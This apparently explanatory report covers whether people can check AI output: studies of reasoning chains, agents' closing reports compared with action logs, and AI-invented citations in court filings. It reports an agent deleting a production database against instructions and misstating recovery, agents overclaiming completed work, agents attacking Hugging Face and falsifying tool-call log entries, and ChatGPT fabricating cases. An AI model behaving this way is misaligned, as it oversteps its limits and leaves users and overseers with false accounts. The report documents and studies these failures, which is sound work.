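This falls below 60 only when more than 11% of readers open the link. The numbers are invented, but in Ding and colleagues' experiment, people even looked at an address for only 10% of answers. At that rate, the link in this example would do slightly more harm than good. Kim and colleagues' participants had a hard question to answer and probably had more reason to look. Even if readers open the link, the page has to contain something that exposes the error, and the audits of AI search found many pages that didn't mention the claim.

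### Which sentence mattered to the model

A reader who treats a reasoning chain as an account of how the model reached its answer has to work out which steps led to which. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can do this.

In one of the problems, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to work out how many metres he runs in a week. Its reasoning chain restates the problem, including the 60 metres, and then says "Hmm, let me break this down step by step". The target sentence, "Each sprint is 60 meters", comes three sentences later. The reader has to pick the earlier sentence that the target depended on, and the restatement looks like the obvious choice.

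The researchers found the answer by deletion. They removed one earlier sentence, left everything else in place, and had the model write the target sentence again. In symbols, let *q* be the question, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on the sentences of the chain, and *M* the sentence the model writes next. The target *s*ₜ depends on an earlier sentence *s*꜀ if

*M*(*q*, all sentences before *s*ₜ) and *M*(*q*, the same sentences without *s*꜀)

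differ in meaning. Another model scored how similar the two versions were from 0 to 10. The researchers counted scores up to 2 as a change and scores of 8 or more as no change, and they left out the cases in between.

Removing the restatement made no real difference, presumably because the question also gives the 60 metres. The correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because removing it led the model to write a different sentence, beginning "So first, maybe I should find".

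Eighty graduates answered 50 such questions, each with four options. As a hint, they also saw how the target sentence would begin after the deletion. They chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, which is about two extra correct answers out of 50. No one answered half of the questions correctly. People with a technical background or experience of AI did no better than others, and neither did people who took longer. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same option, but that option was correct only 40% of the time (the paper's abstract gives 42%, but its body gives 40%).

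The average combines very different results for the two models that wrote the chains. Participants chose correctly 37.8% of the time for DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9% for Qwen3-32B. The Qwen figure is below the rate for guessing, so people evidently had a fairly consistent but wrong idea of what mattered in Qwen's chains.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the low scores. First, deleting a sentence has no effect if the same information appears elsewhere, a problem ContextCite also had. Second, the researchers had the model always choose the most probable next token to rule out random variation, but this can make a tiny influence look decisive. If two continuations have probabilities of 51% and 49%, a deletion that reverses them changes the whole sentence the model writes.

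The test also shows what changes the next sentence, and that change may not affect the answer. In the sprint problem, the model may have stated the same facts in a different order. A reader who picks the restatement is right that "Each sprint is 60 meters" follows from it, but wrong about what led the model to write the sentence at that point. The experiment is good evidence that people can't tell from a reasoning chain which steps caused which. It did not test whether they can use a chain to find a mistake, because both models solved every problem and participants did not judge any answers.

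### Finding a planted mistake

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, had 50 people, recruited through announcements in university classes, look for mistakes in reasoning written in six formats. GPT-5 answered problems in arithmetic, logic and general knowledge, and the researchers kept only the problems it solved correctly in all six formats. They then planted a single mistake in some of the texts, either a wrong calculation or a premise that contradicted the problem or an earlier step.

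In the plain format, the model worked through the problem step by step. In another, it first wrote a plan and then carried it out. In a third, it split the problem into smaller questions, and in a fourth, it applied a general template from earlier problems. The "majority vote" format showed one of five attempts and how many of the five agreed. In the last format, the model was not asked for reasoning and gave only the answer.

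| Format | Chosen as favourite | False alarms on correct texts | Mistakes located | Ease of understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.62 |
| Plain steps | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.12 |
| Smaller questions | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.28 |
| Template | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% | 3.08 |
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% | 3.66 |
| Majority vote | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% | 3.61 |

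Lim and colleagues conclude that the formats people prefer are not the ones that help them find errors. This holds for the format with a plan, which was the most popular but did poorly at both tasks. The preference is slight, though, at 13 votes to 11 among 50 people (26% to 22%). Participants also had some idea of what helped them. When asked which format made errors easiest to detect, they chose plain steps most often, with 16 votes.

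More people chose the format with smaller questions than any other as the best for pinpointing an error, and participants located 90.5% of the mistakes in it, which roughly supports that choice. It also had the highest rate of false alarms, but that rate is based on very few judgments because each participant judged each format only once in this task. The percentages imply five false alarms among 24 correct texts for smaller questions, and probably two among 26 for plain steps. Participants appear to have located 21 of 22 mistakes in plain steps but only 12 of 21 in the plan, which is a more convincing difference. Lim and colleagues report no significance tests with these results.

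The comparison also isn't entirely fair. In the general-knowledge problems, which came with long passages, the researchers planted mistakes only in the formats with smaller questions and templates. Those mistakes may have been harder to spot for reasons unrelated to the format. The reasoning texts were also short and tidy, with about four steps each, so the good result for plain steps may not apply to the long, wandering chains that open models display.

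Readers also said they would rely most on plain steps, with a rating of 4.04 out of 5, and Lim and colleagues treat this as a strength of the format. But high reliance is good only if people don't rely on the steps when the reasoning is wrong, and the researchers planted mistakes only in the other task.

A careful reader could catch every planted mistake from the text on the screen. If the tenant's assistant subtracts the water bill twice, plain steps should help her notice. But if it gives the wrong legal deadline and then counts the days correctly, no layout will reveal the mistake, because every step follows from the one before.

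### Arguments for and against the answer

The test closest to the tenant's situation is in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* by Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026). They recruited high-school graduates who knew enough science to follow an explanation but mostly not enough to solve the problems themselves. The problems came from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

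Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the answer. The other four each saw the answer with either the full reasoning chain, a summary of the chain by a small OpenAI model, a one-sided explanation of why the answer was correct, or arguments for and against it. A different DeepSeek model wrote the last two after the answer was produced, without access to the chain.

The share of wrong answers that people accepted follows from two other figures. Let *r* be the share of right answers accepted, *w* the share of wrong answers accepted and *a* the share of all judgements that were correct. Half of the answers were right, so:

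*a* = (*r* + 1 − *w*) / 2, and therefore *w* = 1 + *r* − 2*a*

For the reasoning chain, this gives 1 + 0.760 − 1.208 = 0.552, or about 55%. The paper also reports *w* directly, with slightly different values:

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Correct judgements | Wrong answers accepted (derived) | Wrong answers accepted (reported) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.9% | 53.8% | 53% | 54.2% |
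| Reasoning chain | 76.0% | 60.4% | 55% | 54.0% |
| Summary | 64.6% | 56.2% | 52% | 51.0% |
| One-sided explanation | 75.0% | 58.3% | 58% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 60.4% | 47% | 46.9% |

According to the abstract, reasoning chains and one-sided explanations make people accept answers regardless of whether they are correct. The results support this fairly well for one-sided explanations, which raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, though much more for right ones. They don't support it for reasoning chains, which raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points but barely changed acceptance of wrong ones (up two points on the derived figures, down 0.2 points on the reported ones).

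The abstract also claims that only the arguments for and against improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Yet people who saw the chain judged just as many answers correctly (60.4%) as those who saw both sides. Those who saw the chain recognised more of the right answers, while those who saw both sides rejected more of the wrong ones. Rejecting more wrong answers is preferable when accepting one would be harmful, which is a fair argument for two-sided explanations, but it isn't evidence that chains fail to help.

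Some of the confusion comes from how Palod and colleagues define false trust, as the share of *accepted* answers that were wrong. It was 47.3% among people who saw only the answer, the highest of any group, and 41.9% among those who saw the reasoning chain. In their introduction, they nevertheless say that chains and one-sided explanations significantly increase false trust compared with no explanation. Their figures show a decrease, and they report no significance tests for them in the main text.

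Based on the reported percentages, people accepted 52 of 96 wrong answers with no explanation and 45 of 96 with arguments on both sides. Even if every judgement were independent, a rough 95% confidence interval for the change would run from a fall of about 21 percentage points to a rise of about 7. The benefit of the reasoning chain on right answers would just reach statistical significance, but only before accounting for each person making eight judgements and the study comparing several groups. The result for two-sided explanations is promising, but it could easily disappear in a larger study.

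### Feeling informed

Palod and colleagues also asked people whether the text had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. The share of yes responses was 83% for the one-sided explanation, 72% for arguments on both sides, 64% for the summary and 56.5% for the reasoning chain. Another model had written the top-rated explanation afterwards to defend the answer, with no record of how the answer was produced. The reasoning chain, rated lowest, was the only one of the four texts that had been part of producing the answer.

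Jacovi and Goldberg warned about this combination, an explanation that is plausible but not faithful. Readers also accepted more wrong answers with this kind of explanation than with any other, though only by a few points. A company that chose explanations by asking users which ones they found helpful would choose this kind.

People judged answers more accurately when they found the chain unhelpful (67% correct) than when they found it helpful (56%). They accepted 36% of answers in the first case and 87% in the second. The paper's percentages imply that 49 of the 87 unhelpful chains came with wrong answers, compared with 51 of the 113 helpful ones. A muddled chain may therefore be a weak sign that the answer is wrong, and a summariser could remove that sign by tidying up the chain. That would fit the lower score for summaries, though the difference between summaries and chains is small enough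 to be chance.

The results for people who said they couldn't solve a problem are the most relevant to non-experts. These people judged correctly 46.7% of the time with only the answer, 58.9% with the chain, 57.0% with the summary, 56.7% with arguments on both sides and 51.2% with the one-sided explanation. People who thought they might solve the problem with more time did best with arguments on both sides, at 64.0%. These subgroups are even smaller, so the order of the formats means little, but the results don't support the idea that non-experts should never see a chain.

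An example in the paper also shows a weakness of two-sided explanations. The model had solved an integral correctly, and the case against its answer listed mistakes someone could make, such as forgetting to divide by two, but identified none in the actual solution. A model that has to argue against every answer will also object to correct ones, and a non-expert may not be able to tell an empty objection from a serious one.

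### From exam problems to daily use

Clickable sources, plain steps, the full reasoning chain and arguments on both sides seem to have helped. The reason is clearest for sources and plain steps, which give the reader something to check. Lim and colleagues cite Fok and Weld, who argued that explanations help only when they let people verify the answer, and Vasconcelos and colleagues, who found that people verify only if it takes little effort. Even a long one-sided explanation may give a non-expert nothing she can check.

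How much any of this would help in daily use depends on how often the assistant is right. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, half of the answers were wrong, which is far worse than most people experience with ordinary questions. Suppose instead that an assistant gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and that people accept them at the same rates as in the experiment:

| | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
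|---|---|---|
| Reasoning chain | 216 | 55 |
| Arguments for and against | 291 | 47 |
| Accepting everything | 0 | 100 |

Showing readers arguments on both sides would save them from about 8 more wrong answers than showing them the reasoning chain would, but it would also lead them to reject about 75 more right ones. This is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer is at least nine times as bad as rejecting a right one, which is probably true for a dose of medicine but not for a museum's opening hours. In practice, people who use a mostly reliable assistant would come to accept more of what it tells them, so both numbers would change.

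Another difference is that the participants in these experiments knew their task was to judge answers or look for errors, and some earned money for doing it well. The tenant only wants to know when she will get her money. She may not think to question the answer, and then she won't open the link or check the steps, so overreliance could be higher in daily use than in the experiments. On the other hand, she has more than 25 cents at stake, and she can phone the housing agency or ask a neighbour. Palod and colleagues tried to design their experiment to rule out such outside help.

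The tasks may matter most. Arithmetic and exam problems have one right answer, and readers can check most of the steps towards it. Many everyday questions depend on a fact that the reader doesn't know, and on whether it applies to her. Kim and colleagues' factual questions are closer to these, and their study is the largest of those that recorded reliance on wrong answers, so its finding on sources is the most likely to carry over to everyday use. But its participants answered set questions, with sources that the researchers had chosen in advance.

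A two-sided explanation could still be useful to the tenant if the case against the answer was specific. She could look up an objection such as "some states have recently shortened this period," but a warning that the assistant may have misread the law would leave her with nothing specific to check.

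## AI agents: their accounts of their own actions compared with action logs

The tenant's assistant only gives her information. An AI agent also acts for its user, through tools such as a browser, a payment system or a database, and then reports what it did. The user may find that report as hard to judge as a claim about a legal deadline, but there is often better evidence to check it against.

An agent leaves three records. The surrounding software records each tool call and its result in the action log. The agent continues its reasoning chain between those calls. The closing report is the final message to the user, who often reads only this record.

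### One flight change, three records

Suppose a traveller asks an agent to move her Friday flight to Saturday morning, spend no more than €50 on the change, and tell her hotel. The agent reports that she is now on the 07:40 flight, that the change cost €45, and that it has emailed the hotel. The other two records look like this:

| Step | Reasoning chain | Action log |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look for Saturday morning flights | Search: 07:40 for €45, 11:15 for €85 |
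| 2 | The 07:40 is within her limit, so book it | Change to 07:40: failed, no seats left |
| 3 | Try the other morning flight | Change to 11:15: confirmed, €85 charged |
| 4 | Email the hotel about the later arrival | No entry |

The agent's report is wrong about the flight, the price and the hotel. The reasoning chain is more accurate, but it mentions the email only as a plan. The log is the authoritative record of what the agent did because the model doesn't write it. The entry "confirmed, €85 charged" came from the booking software and doesn't depend on what the model wrote afterwards.

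It is harder to establish that the email was never sent than that the flight was wrong. If the agent handed the hotel over to a second agent, whose actions are logged in a separate file, the lack of an email in this log doesn't show that no email was sent. The log also records only what the airline's system replied at the time. To find out which flight she is on now, the traveller can check the airline's booking page, which doesn't require understanding logs.

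### The Replit database

Replit sells an AI agent that builds software from instructions in plain language. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was using it to build an app for his company, SaaStr, which runs an online community for software entrepreneurs. He was working without a developer, so he depended on what the agent told him about his database.

According to SaaStr, the agent deleted the live production database, which held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. SaaStr says this happened during a code freeze, after eleven warnings in capital letters against unauthorised changes. The record counts come from SaaStr alone, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in a 20 July post quoted by NDTV that the agent had deleted production data. He called this "unacceptable".

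The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed all versions of the database, according to his post of 19 July, which The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes. He tried a rollback anyway, and it worked. Fortune (2025) writes that he recovered the data "manually", which may only mean that he started the rollback himself. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that included database changes.

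SaaStr says the agent "lied" (the quotation marks are SaaStr's), but also reports that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, which makes ignorance at least as likely as lying. A log could have shown Lemkin whether the agent had run the commands needed to destroy every version of the database. It could not have shown whether a rollback was possible, because that depended on Replit's product, but it could have shown whether the agent had tried one.

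SaaStr's further claim that the agent tried to conceal the deletion is less well supported. Lemkin complained that the agent had produced fake data and reports and had lied about a software test, but The Register places that complaint before the deletion.

Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development and production databases, improve its rollback system and add a mode for planning without changing code. He also promised Lemkin a refund and a post-mortem. SaaStr adds that the agent now has access to the internal documentation. Replit's 2026 documentation describes the database separation, with a production database for each published app. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, customers on the Core plan can restore that database to any point in the previous seven days.

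Separating the development and production databases doesn't prevent all data loss. When a user publishes an app, Replit copies the agent's structural changes from the development database to the production database, including any deletions of columns and tables. A user who publishes because the agent's report sounds fine may therefore lose production data.

### How often closing reports are wrong

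In April 2025, Chowdhury and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model had produced claims of having run code when it had no tool for doing so. When users questioned these claims, the model generated justifications for them. OpenAI later attributed o3's false claims to the model's training, in which graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful.

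Researchers can measure false reports without deciding whether the model meant to deceive anyone. *MCAIR* (2026) does this with two quantities. Let *x* be the user's instruction, *τ* the record of what the agent did and *R* its closing report. Then φ_exec(*x*, *τ*) is 1 if the record supports the conclusion that the agent completed the task and 0 if not, and φ_report(*x*, *R*) is 1 if the report claims or strongly implies completion and 0 if not. The report is false when

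φ_report(*x*, *R*) > φ_exec(*x*, *τ*)

An agent that fails and admits it scores 0 on both, so its report is faithful.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, applied a similar test to 12 recent models. They gave each agent a collection of files to review, such as the code of a billing service or a software team's backlog, and asked it to describe how it had scoped the review. A program then checked the tool calls to see which files the agent had opened. In 774 of 1,140 runs, or 68%, the agent left at least one file unread. A judge model sorted the reports from those runs:

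| Model | Incomplete runs | Claimed a complete review | Didn't mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| All 12 models | 774 | 53% | 28% | 20% |

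An agent's claim to have reviewed every file was therefore very unreliable in this experiment. Agents made that claim falsely in 409 runs and read at least part of every file in 366. Even if they made the claim in all 366, more than half of their claims were false.

Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates shouldn't be applied to short tasks. But the test was lenient in counting a file as read if the agent had seen a single line unique to it. In 18% of passing runs, the agent had read less than half of the text.

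The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 77%, but their users knew that the files still needed checking.

To correct o3's false claims, OpenAI trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for reporting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still reported a complete review in 48% of their incomplete runs. This doesn't prove that the training failed, because these reviews were long but possible, and a model that has learned to report that it can't do a task may not have learned to report that it stopped early.

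False reports are also common in ordinary work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with the session records and found that 37% of the reports contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or didn't support.

Many such claims accompany work that the agent really did. In one case, an agent reported that a website's new version was "deployed and healthy". The log showed that the old version had passed the health check before the new one started. In another, the agent made the requested changes and passed 225 tests, but sent the result to the wrong place and reported "Done".

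Yang and colleagues classified 339 claims that agents had admitted were false or unsupported after users challenged them. Only 13 (4%) misstated whether or when the agent had taken an action, or what that action had changed. In 69%, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. The sample excludes errors that no user noticed, so the true proportions may differ. Still, the results suggest that readers who can find the right log entry will often also need to know what the logged action achieved.

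Some false reports are easier than others to spot from an action log. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested agents on AppWorld, a set of simulated personal apps, and compared their claims with the final contents of the apps' databases. Among agent designs that explicitly signalled completion, agents claimed success in 76% of failures. Typically, the agent had looked things up, changed nothing, and then said it had finished. If the log shows only searches, someone who knows only that the task required a change could tell that the report is false.

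### Why the agent did it

The traveller's log shows that the agent spent €85 when her limit was €50, but not why. The agent may have lost track of the limit, or it may have prioritised a Saturday arrival over the price. The reasoning chain for that step doesn't mention the limit, but a chain can omit a factor that affected the decision. If she asks the agent, she gets a post-hoc explanation. In the Replit case, SaaStr writes that the agent "panicked" when its database queries came back empty. A log could show empty results followed by a destructive command, but not whether the agent panicked.

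A counterfactual test would be better evidence. An engineer could rerun the task several times in a copy of the booking system, restating the limit just before the payment in some runs and changing it to €100 in others, and compare what the agent buys. The traveller doesn't have such a copy, and running the test on the airline's real site would mean repeating the purchase.

Finding the reasons for agents' actions in a serious incident can take extensive work. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents undergoing a security test took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three outside researchers worked at OpenAI for six days to reconstruct the agents' conduct, interviewed nine of its researchers, and used about $400,000 worth of access to AI models. They had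 more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the raw reasoning chains.

Even with the agents' reasoning and messages as well as their actions to go on, they concluded only tentatively that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" an attempt to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

The transcripts were too long for people to read, so the researchers left much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which they describe as often unreliable. One agent summarised a deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators.

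In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some of the entries for their tool calls. The cases METR found were only small experiments and easy to spot, but they undermine the main reason for preferring a log to an agent's report, which is that the agent can't alter what goes into the log. The investigation did not try to establish what in the models' training had produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR expects that a full inquiry, including such root causes, could take weeks or months.

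### A log that the traveller could read

Raw logs are long. In the sessions Yang and colleagues studied, agents made an average of 35 tool calls to deal with one disputed claim. Most log entries are searches and file reads, and a non-expert cannot tell which of them matter.

Three lines would be enough for the traveller: "Flight changed to Saturday 11:15. €85 charged (your limit: €50). No email sent." They give the result of each thing she asked for in her terms, including what did not happen. Ordinary software should fill them in from the log using fixed rules, because lines written by the model would just be a second closing report. For a review of many files, the summary could include a count such as "41 of 60 files opened". Such a count would have exposed the false claims of completeness in Smyth and colleagues' experiment, and their own program computed these counts without using a model.

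A second model might catch mistakes that fixed rules won't, such as an agent running a real health check on the wrong version. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in a report with the record of the work. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. In one case, an agent had claimed that a list had "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user scrolls down, and the detector flagged the claim because the code contained a "Load more" button instead. In a simpler check, GPT-6 Astra got the same records and a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims. It found 60% of them, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same team built the detector and labelled the test cases, so the detector may do less well elsewhere. A non-expert would still have to decide which to believe when the detector and the agent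 disagree.

Leaving users to find such discrepancies themselves seems unwise. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users about ways agents depart from what people expect, including misreporting their own actions. The failures that participants rated most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice. These are the opinions of people who use agents regularly, not tests of what people notice.

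### Logging duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act makes logs compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for listed uses, such as selecting job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, and safety components of certain regulated products. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name, to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other EU or national law sets a different period. Article 26 puts the same duty on deployers, the organisations that use the system in their work.

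These duties don't apply yet. An EU amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the regulated products.

None of the three articles gives the person affected a right to see the log or requires that a non-expert be able to read it. The right to reasons for a decision is separate. An agent that rebooks flights or builds an app would also not normally count as high-risk, so whether the traveller can see a log of what the agent did with her money depends mostly on the company that sells the agent.

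## Court filings and legal research tools

Whether the traveller can check her agent's report depends mostly on the company that sells the agent. In court, whoever signs a filing must check its sources and is responsible for them, even if an AI tool found them.

### The invented cases in Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York, claiming that a metal serving cart had struck his knee during a flight. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim because he had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the two-year period, and he needed earlier court decisions that supported this.

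Schwartz had practised only in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases. According to the judge's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023), he turned to ChatGPT, which he took for "a super search engine". ChatGPT's first answer cited no cases. When he asked it to provide case law and show him more cases, it made them up, and the court filing relied on them.

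Avianca's lawyers reported two weeks later that they couldn't find most of the cases. Castel couldn't find several of them either, and ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies. They handed over excerpts that ChatGPT had written, including one from *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. That excerpt begins as a claim over a man's death and turns into a claim by a passenger kept off an overbooked flight. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". Mata's lawyers eventually admitted that six of the decisions did not exist.

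Schwartz had also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. It replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main American legal databases. It said the same about the other cases.

ChatGPT's false confirmation that the case was real read much like a true one would have. Naming two databases made the reply more plausible, but neither contained the case, so ChatGPT can't have based its reply on finding the case there. It generated this post-hoc explanation the same way it generated the case. If an assistant does look a case up, the record it retrieves is evidence that the case exists, and its assurance adds no further evidence.

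It would have been better to check the citation. ChatGPT had given it as 925 F.3d 1339, meaning volume 925 of the third series of the Federal Reporter, page 1339. That page is part of a different case, *J.D. v. Azar*. Schwartz knew of free websites where he could look up a decision by its citation. He had looked for *Varghese* and failed to find it, but assumed it was unpublished or hard to get.

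It is unclear when Schwartz asked ChatGPT his question. He first said the reply had falsely reassured him, and later said it had confirmed a suspicion he already had. Castel treated the changing story as evidence of bad faith. He imposed a $5,000 penalty jointly on Schwartz, the firm, and the colleague who had signed the filing without reading any of the cases. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge ChatGPT had named as the author of an invented opinion. Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, and wrote that the record would have looked quite different if the lawyers had admitted early on what they had done.

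In a footnote that matters more for today's tools, Castel wrote that the filing also cited real cases, but that all except one case and part of another failed to support the points for which the lawyers cited them. Looking up the citations would have exposed the six invented cases, but someone had to read the real ones to see that they did not support the lawyers' points.

### Research tools that link to real cases

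Companies that sell legal research tools offered retrieval-augmented generation as the remedy. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested LexisNexis's tool, Lexis+ AI, and two from Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw.

The researchers wrote 202 questions and registered them publicly before running the test, so that they couldn't later choose the ones the tools failed. The questions included bar exam problems, points on which courts in different regions disagree, recently overturned cases, and questions built on a false premise. The researchers entered each question into the tools by hand between March and May 2024 and graded the answers themselves. A fourth person, working only from the written criteria, graded a sample of 48 answers and agreed with the original grades on 85% of them.

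The researchers counted two kinds of error as hallucinations. An answer is *incorrect* if it contains a false statement, and *misgrounded* if the statement is true but the cited source doesn't support it. Their example is the constitutional right to same-sex marriage, which the US Supreme Court recognized in *Obergefell v. Hodges*. An answer that denies this right is incorrect, while one that affirms it but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, the case on police questioning, is misgrounded. The researchers graded refusals, and correct answers with no citation for their main points, as incomplete.

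| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

The last column, calculated from the others, shows that Ask Practical Law AI seems as safe as Lexis+ AI only because so many of its answers were incomplete. All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without a legal database.

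The published examples are mostly false statements that cite a real case. Westlaw's tool attributed a rule about fraudulent loans to a Supreme Court decision, *Robers v. United States*, that held the opposite. Lexis+ AI described an earlier case as good law and cited the decision that had overturned it. When asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI offered a real decision by another judge. LexisNexis could still call these citations hallucination-free because each link led to a real document. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot.

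They also noticed that Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing any case. They suspect that the software added citations after writing the answer and suppressed any case that Westlaw had flagged as no longer good law. In one example, the wording of an uncited statement appeared in a search result below the answer, from a Missouri decision that the state's Supreme Court had overruled. If they are right, this would be the reverse of post-rationalisation, because the software left out a source that the model apparently used, and did so where a lawyer most needed to see it.

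These rates are for products from spring 2024. LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon after, and the models behind such tools have changed several times since.

More recent court decisions show that the problem continues, but not how often it occurs. In 2023, Casetext, the company that first sold the research assistant CoCounsel, claimed that the tool "does not make up facts". In April 2026, a lawyer in *United States v. Farris* admitted using CoCounsel, by then a Westlaw product, for a filing with errors. According to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, the appeals court warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted providers.

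### What the signature certifies

In US federal courts, the duty to check comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which long predates chatbots. Anyone who presents a document to the court certifies, to the best of their knowledge after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal arguments are based on existing law or on a reasonable case for changing it.

The rule requires an inquiry but doesn't guarantee a correct result. Castel cites earlier rulings that an incorrect statement of law doesn't by itself breach the rule. In his part of the country, a judge who raises the matter on their own initiative must also find bad faith to impose sanctions. If the other side asks for sanctions, the lawyer gets 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing, and after that an unreasonable statement can be enough. A lawyer who reads a real case and honestly misunderstands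 it will therefore probably escape a penalty, while one who cites a case without opening it and then defends it probably won't.

England's High Court set out a similar duty in *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), ruling that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources. A barrister had cited five non-existent cases in a housing claim against a London council. In a second case heard at the same time, a solicitor had relied on research that his client had done partly with AI, and 18 of the 45 cited cases did not exist. The fact that the research came from his client was no defence. The judges referred both lawyers to their professional regulators but decided against contempt proceedings.

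### The penalties of 2026

The largest amount Vaquill found for a case involving a US lawyer was $110,204.38, which a court in Oregon ordered in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* in December 2025 and March 2026. After the fake cases were discovered, the lawyers deleted the citations but left the statements of law in place. The court called this a coverup, which seems fair because the deletion removed the only visible sign that the statements had no support.

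Suspension can be a heavier penalty for a lawyer than a fine. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (June 2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The court said they might have fared better if they had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they first corrected the filing. In a Massachusetts insurance dispute, a judge barred a lawyer from the case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 in costs over false citations in three filings, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

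Most penalties are far smaller. Vaquill counted 587 US entries involving lawyers in a public database of such cases, and only 158 recorded a payment of more than a dollar. The median of those payments was $3,000, which includes the other side's legal fees as well as fines.

### Rules on disclosing AI use

Some courts ask for more than the ordinary signature. By May 2024, more than 25 federal judges had issued orders telling lawyers to disclose or limit their use of AI, according to Magesh and colleagues. The Fifth Circuit, which hears appeals from Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered a certification rule for all its cases but decided against it. In *Lnu*, the Ninth Circuit required certification only from the firm it had just sanctioned, for two years.

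A general rule requiring lawyers to disclose AI use could remind them to check their citations and help judges decide which filings to check more closely. But a lawyer's signature already covers every citation, however it was found, and disclosure doesn't show whether a cited case supports the argument. Disclosure will also distinguish fewer filings as lawyers come to use AI for most of their work. The narrow version of the rule seems easier to defend because it applies to lawyers who have already failed to check.

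### What Charlotin's database counts

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, maintains the database most people cite for the scale of the problem. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives his total as 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin says he includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI had made up, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. An entry doesn't necessarily mean the court imposed a sanction, and many entries don't concern lawyers.

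The number of cases per quarter fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* describes an analysis of 20 models that would fit this explanation but has not yet been peer reviewed.

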